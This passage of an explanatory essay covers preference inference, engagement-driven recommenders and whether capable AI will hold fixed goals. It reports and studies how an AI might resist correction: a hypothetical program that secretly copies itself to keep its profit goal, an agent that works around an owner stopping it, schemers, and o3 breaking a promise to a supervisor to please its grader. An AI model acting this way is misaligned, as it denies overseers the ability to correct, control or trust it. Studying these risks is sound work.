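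In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, there is a probability q that the thoughtful self is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". While the thoughtful self is interested, an item is worth v on average. The time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. On average, a visit gives

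items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self is interested, and the second covers the time after, when only impulse keeps the user there. If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self decides not to visit. The table uses invented values of v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
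|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (would be 19) | 0 (would be −4) |

A company that tracks only visit length sees the same rise from 10 items to 14 whether it has made its users better or worse off. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits get longer until people suddenly quit. This happens even though the company in the model is trying to serve its users, not to sell advertisements. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case the benefit to users can rise for a while before it falls.

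The model contains no data, and it assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones. This assumption is fairly reasonable, but it is a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected data from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they took the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what the person would engage with, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

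People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger and hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, but not a bad one across all tweets.

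Milli and colleagues then ranked the tweets in each person's feed by that person's answers. This reduced the anger, but it mostly removed tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People may therefore sincerely ask for a feed that makes them more partisan. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and a real platform might find more civil ones.

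### Alternatives to taking behaviour at face value

One remedy is to model people's errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort sensibly. A program could then treat a habit as a way to avoid the time and effort of planning, and give more weight to choices people thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had already objected that this approach is extremely difficult in practice and treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

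*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids specifying the errors by training a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards people were really pursuing. The network learns to infer the rewards from the behaviour. It did nearly as well as possible on an existing test with flawed behaviour, and also worked on simulated robot tasks. But somebody has to know the true rewards in the training examples, and people have to behave similarly later. An experimenter who tells someone which object to move knows the true reward, but nobody can label the man's forty checks with what he really wanted.

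If the model of people's errors is inaccurate, the calculation still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that in some settings a tiny error in the model can produce an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier methods assume people follow a fixed policy, although people often learn as they go.

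A program could instead try to satisfy considered judgements, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought it over. That would help the man with the phone if he has never noticed how often he checks it. Considered judgements are harder to satisfy when they change. On Sunday evening he may decide that ten checks a day are enough, but on Monday he may want to check more often because he is waiting for news of his sister's operation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and that it is unclear which should take priority. Preference reversals also suggest that asking people what they want helps to create the answer. Platforms rarely have such answers, so they would have to predict most of them from behaviour.

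Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than maximise anyone's preferences. They accept that a single reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against cost. A general assistant, they suggest, should act as a good assistant would, admitting uncertainty about what someone wants and refusing to harm others. If someone had to choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom, and had no settled preference, a good assistant would explain the options without pretending to know which is better.

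Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already do something similar. When people compare a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The main difficulty is deciding on the norms, which the researchers leave to society. An assistant that follows good norms must still work out what its user wants, but it has less reason to act on a doubtful guess.

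All these approaches become harder if the machine can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he did. He rates the first one at −100 and each later one at 100. After three, the total is already 100, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

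Using only a person's original preferences can trap them in views they would otherwise outgrow, even though it seems safer. It can also push them into a life they hate. For example, Derek longs to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he can't stand it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing, so in Bob's case the system does nothing. *Constructive Alignment* argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell whether it respected their wishes or shaped them.

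Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it. But a friend usually has much less to gain than a platform does from changing what someone wants.

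## Whether capable artificial agents will hold fixed goals

Many writers on AI risk expect that a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong idea of what people want would not let them correct it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses behind this worry. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some subgoals, such as surviving, acquiring resources and keeping their final goals as they are, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

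Some invented numbers show why a machine might protect its goal. Suppose a program manages a supermarket chain, and its final goal is to maximise profit. Its owners want to change that goal to include treating suppliers fairly. The program predicts 100 units of profit if it keeps its goal and 80 if they change it. It could secretly copy itself to another computer, which would cost 1 unit and have a 10% chance of preventing the change. The expected gain before that cost is 0.1 × (100 − 80) = 2 units, which is more than the cost, so the program makes the copy.

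This argument assumes a fixed goal in two places. The program uses its present goal to judge a future in which it would have a different one. It also applies that goal to everything it could do, including actions unrelated to running shops. A policy that was only good at setting prices and ordering stock would do neither. People do these things with only some of their goals. The woman readily gives up the omelette when she hears that the office is providing breakfast, but she would probably refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about her sister.

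### Doubts drawn from human action

In the online book *Better without AI* (2023), Chapman applies to AI the claim that people act mostly on concrete opportunities, without consulting explicit goals. He objects in the chapter "Motivation, Morals, and Monsters" that speculation about autonomous AI relies on simplistic theories of motivation. If people are intelligent and still act mostly on concrete opportunities, then intelligence alone is not a reason to expect a fixed goal. That seems right, but it shows only that a capable agent could lack one. AI agents might still differ from people in this respect, because developers train them very differently from the way evolution and upbringing shape people.

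Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked a similar question about artificial general intelligences (AGIs) in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Writers on AI risk often assume that such a machine has an outermost loop that directs all its abilities toward one unchanging goal. People don't seem to have such a loop, since they can question their goals and give them up.

One answer to the post describes how values could change without a fixed goal directing the process. When a learning system meets an unfamiliar kind of situation, it may need a new value to guide it. It looks for one that works in that situation and fits its existing values as closely as possible. For example, someone who believes in kindness and in not stealing might meet a case that neither rule covers, and work out a further principle. Such a system might still resist a sudden change by its developers,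 because that would distort the values it already had.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. Every real agent, including a person, is a pseudo-agent in this sense, because working out the best possible action takes too much computation. Pseudo-agents range from very weak ones, such as a thermostat, to much stronger ones that might fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

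Grace imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, much as Pengi kills bees. It would not look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent.

Customers might prefer goal-directed machines, because a machine that can take an objective and work out the rest saves them effort. But if machines close to pure maximisers tend to do damage whenever someone states their goal slightly wrong, customers also have a reason to choose less goal-directed ones. Grace points out that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. She also thinks that humans are already close enough to maximisers to be alarming, so being a pseudo-agent does not make a machine safe.

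The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that a neural network might have "messy" goal-directedness, produced by a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger. His human example is someone who has no wish for a cookie until they pass the jar, and then takes one without having decided to. He questions a picture often used in discussions of AI risk, in which a "goal slot" holds the machine's goals and a separate engine works out how to achieve them. Training could then replace the goals without changing the engine.

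In a messy agent, values can interfere with performance. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, however hard Bob tries, because Bob's compassion interferes. A machine that behaved well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, might have the same trouble as Bob.

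But people can also reason through unfamiliar tasks, and Carlsmith expects that useful AI systems will need this ability too. He thinks human behaviour falls somewhere between brittle habit and flexible pursuit of goals, and that the behaviour of even somewhat superhuman machines may as well.

### Whether long tasks require a lasting goal

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that capable machines are still likely to have lasting goals. He reasoned that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long, difficult task in full, so a machine that completes such tasks must keep finding new ways to reach the same target when something goes wrong. Soares defines wanting by this behaviour, whatever is happening inside the machine, so he considers being good at long tasks and having wants almost the same thing.

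Agre and Chapman also assumed that nobody can plan everything in advance, but concluded that people must respond to each situation as it comes. Soares agrees and adds that those responses must lead to a particular outcome. Ginsberg's example of a person who shuts the baby in the bathroom to finish the tower supports Soares's point.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. Someone could ask it the same question about Y and get an equally good answer. By asking again after every setback, they could complete a long task and still change the goal whenever they liked. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) argues similarly that current systems apply their intelligence when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. Their abilities come from selection for doing tasks well, whereas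 animals' come from selection for survival.

Christiano's reply weakens Soares's case considerably. A chess program can respond to every move its opponent makes, but it does nothing if someone tips over the board. A long task requires a goal that lasts as long as the task, but it doesn't require a final goal that the machine would defend against its owners.

The reply is less reassuring about a program that keeps asking a model for the next step and carries out the answers. The program as a whole may pursue X relentlessly, even if the model would have helped just as readily with Y. If its owner tries to stop it halfway, a program with a lot of practice at getting around setbacks might treat this as another setback and try to get around the owner.

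### Whether exploitation would make machines consistent

Other defenders of fixed goals rely on coherence arguments. A machine with circular preferences could lose money through trades like those in Lichtenstein's interview with the student. A capable machine would notice the losses and correct its preferences until they fit a utility function. It would then have one standard for all its choices.

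Grace agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but is unsure where it leads. In her example, a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent with its other preferences and decides to value oranges and pears equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are as circular as before. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful corrections, though she does not know.

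A more basic problem is that any behaviour fits some utility function if we define the outcomes specifically enough. Even the circular choices between porridge, toast and eggs fit one if we treat "porridge when the alternative was toast" and "porridge when the alternative was eggs" as different outcomes. We can therefore use a coherence argument to predict a machine's behaviour only if we also assume what kinds of outcomes the machine cares about. To reach Bostrom's conclusion, we have to assume that it cares about the state of the world beyond its present task.

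A more useful approach is to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described six abilities that make an agent more goal-directed:

- It understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- It considers many possible plans, including long ones.
- It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- It takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
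- Its parts work together on a single plan.
- It adapts the plan when circumstances change.

An agent can have a lot of one ability and little of another. A satnav that sends drivers around a traffic jam chooses by outcomes to a limited extent, but it has no model of itself as part of the world. People have all six abilities, though their goals conflict and they often don't look far ahead.

Ngo argues that machines will not acquire these abilities just by becoming more intelligent, because training has to select for them. He expects companies to have strong economic reasons to train machines that way. Even a machine that was strong in all six abilities might never seek power if its goal was to remain under human control.

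### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers have begun to measure some of these properties in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected models' preferences between outcomes, sampling each one independently. The preferences were highly consistent with one another, and more so in larger models. In some cases, models valued themselves above people.

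Ariely's students could keep their prices consistent by remembering the first one and fitting the others to it. A model whose answers are sampled independently cannot adjust one answer to match another, so something in the trained network must produce the common order. But a model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may not use that ranking when it acts.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well models keep to a goal while they act. Each model managed a simulated investment fund. In the main version, its assigned goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, simulated emails and news articles pressed it to put profit first but never ordered it to. In others, it had to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards its main goal, then switch back.

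The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal, compared with runs without pressure or switching. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. Under pressure alone, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When the researchers reversed the goals, so that the model was supposed to seek profit and the messages favoured low emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all of this drift.

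The same strong wording did not stop models from drifting when they had to switch goals. The longer they had spent pursuing profit, the more they drifted. They were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy new ones of the wrong kind. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, some with 64 such quarters.

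Arike and colleagues tested whether the models were losing track of their goal or falling into a routine. Filler text of the same length mostly caused much less drift than the period of seeking profit, which suggests that distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. The researchers then replaced the models' own earlier replies with random strings. The more random strings there were, the more the models drifted, as if continuing the pattern.

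In human terms, this looks more like habit than forgetting, since the goal was still in the model's input. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. All four models date from 2024, and the test was already too easy for the best one, so the scores are a poor guide to newer models.

A model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of this kind (bias) from errors that vary when the model repeats the task (variance). It defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

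Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and we measure error by squaring the distance from it. A model that always answers 13 has an average error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average error of 9, but its answers average 10, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 16 the other half has an average error of 18, with 9 from bias and 9 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

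Across all the tasks and frontier models that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. This counts against the idea that a machine will steadily pursue the wrong goal through a long task. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

However, a low incoherence score would not have shown that a model had a goal. A model that makes the same mistake every time out of habit scores 0, like the woman who always reaches for the coffee she no longer likes.

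### A test for one particular goal

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking, a goal that a language model might pick up in training. In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from an automated grader that scores each answer. A model could learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

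To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

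| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is close to the contingency test for rats and people, except that the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the reward, not the reward itself. By that standard, the late version was acting on the goal of getting the grader's approval. The early version's result is harder to interpret, because that version broke the promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents drew attention to honesty.

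Other experiments in the paper support the main result. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in trivial choices such as whether to use double quotes. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and a copy that researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

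Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen this tendency, because trying to please the grader scores well in many environments. Training on varied tasks might therefore produce something like a general goal, even if nobody intends it to. But they don't treat reward-seeking as a fixed trait, since the same model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat and think about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training. A goal like that would pass the laboratory test in one setting but might fail it in another.

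### The risks of each design

The main advantage of a correct fixed goal is that it applies even in situations nobody thought to test. If the goal is slightly wrong, the error affects every situation, and the machine has a reason to hide it. More tests do not help much if the machine recognises them and behaves well until they are over.

Behaviour that depends on context poses a different problem for testers. Suppose a machine behaves harmfully in 1 of every 1,000 situations. If its developers test it in 100 situations chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people then each use it once a day, it will behave harmfully about 1,000 times a day. Running 5,000 tests would reduce the chance of missing the problem to below 1%, but only if harmful situations come up about as often in the tests as they do in real use.

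A machine without a fixed goal has less reason to resist correction, but it may take more work to correct. If it runs on local habits, as Pengi does, it may need retraining for each kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training could teach a reward-seeking model what graders want in particular settings without changing what it is trying to do. They cite an earlier study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training carried over significantly less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

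Chapman does not think a lack of human-like goals makes AI safe either. In another chapter of *Better without AI*, available in audio as Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023), he writes that AI systems could cause the kind of harm we associate with agents while acting quite unlike human ones. In one of his scenarios, systems that produce whatever keeps people engaged stir up political conflict until it ends in a world war, although none of them has war as a goal or resists being switched off. The scenario is speculative, but it assumes only a stronger version of what recommendation systems already do.

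In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith tries to avoid both kinds of risk. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely and, where possible, have no long-term aims beyond that. The most important motives would then be those for rejecting any option that involves going rogue, such as escaping human control. If those motives were reliable, developers could tolerate more mistakes in the rest of the system's values. But the system would have to refuse such options in every situation it might face, so this design still needs at least one disposition that does not change with the context.
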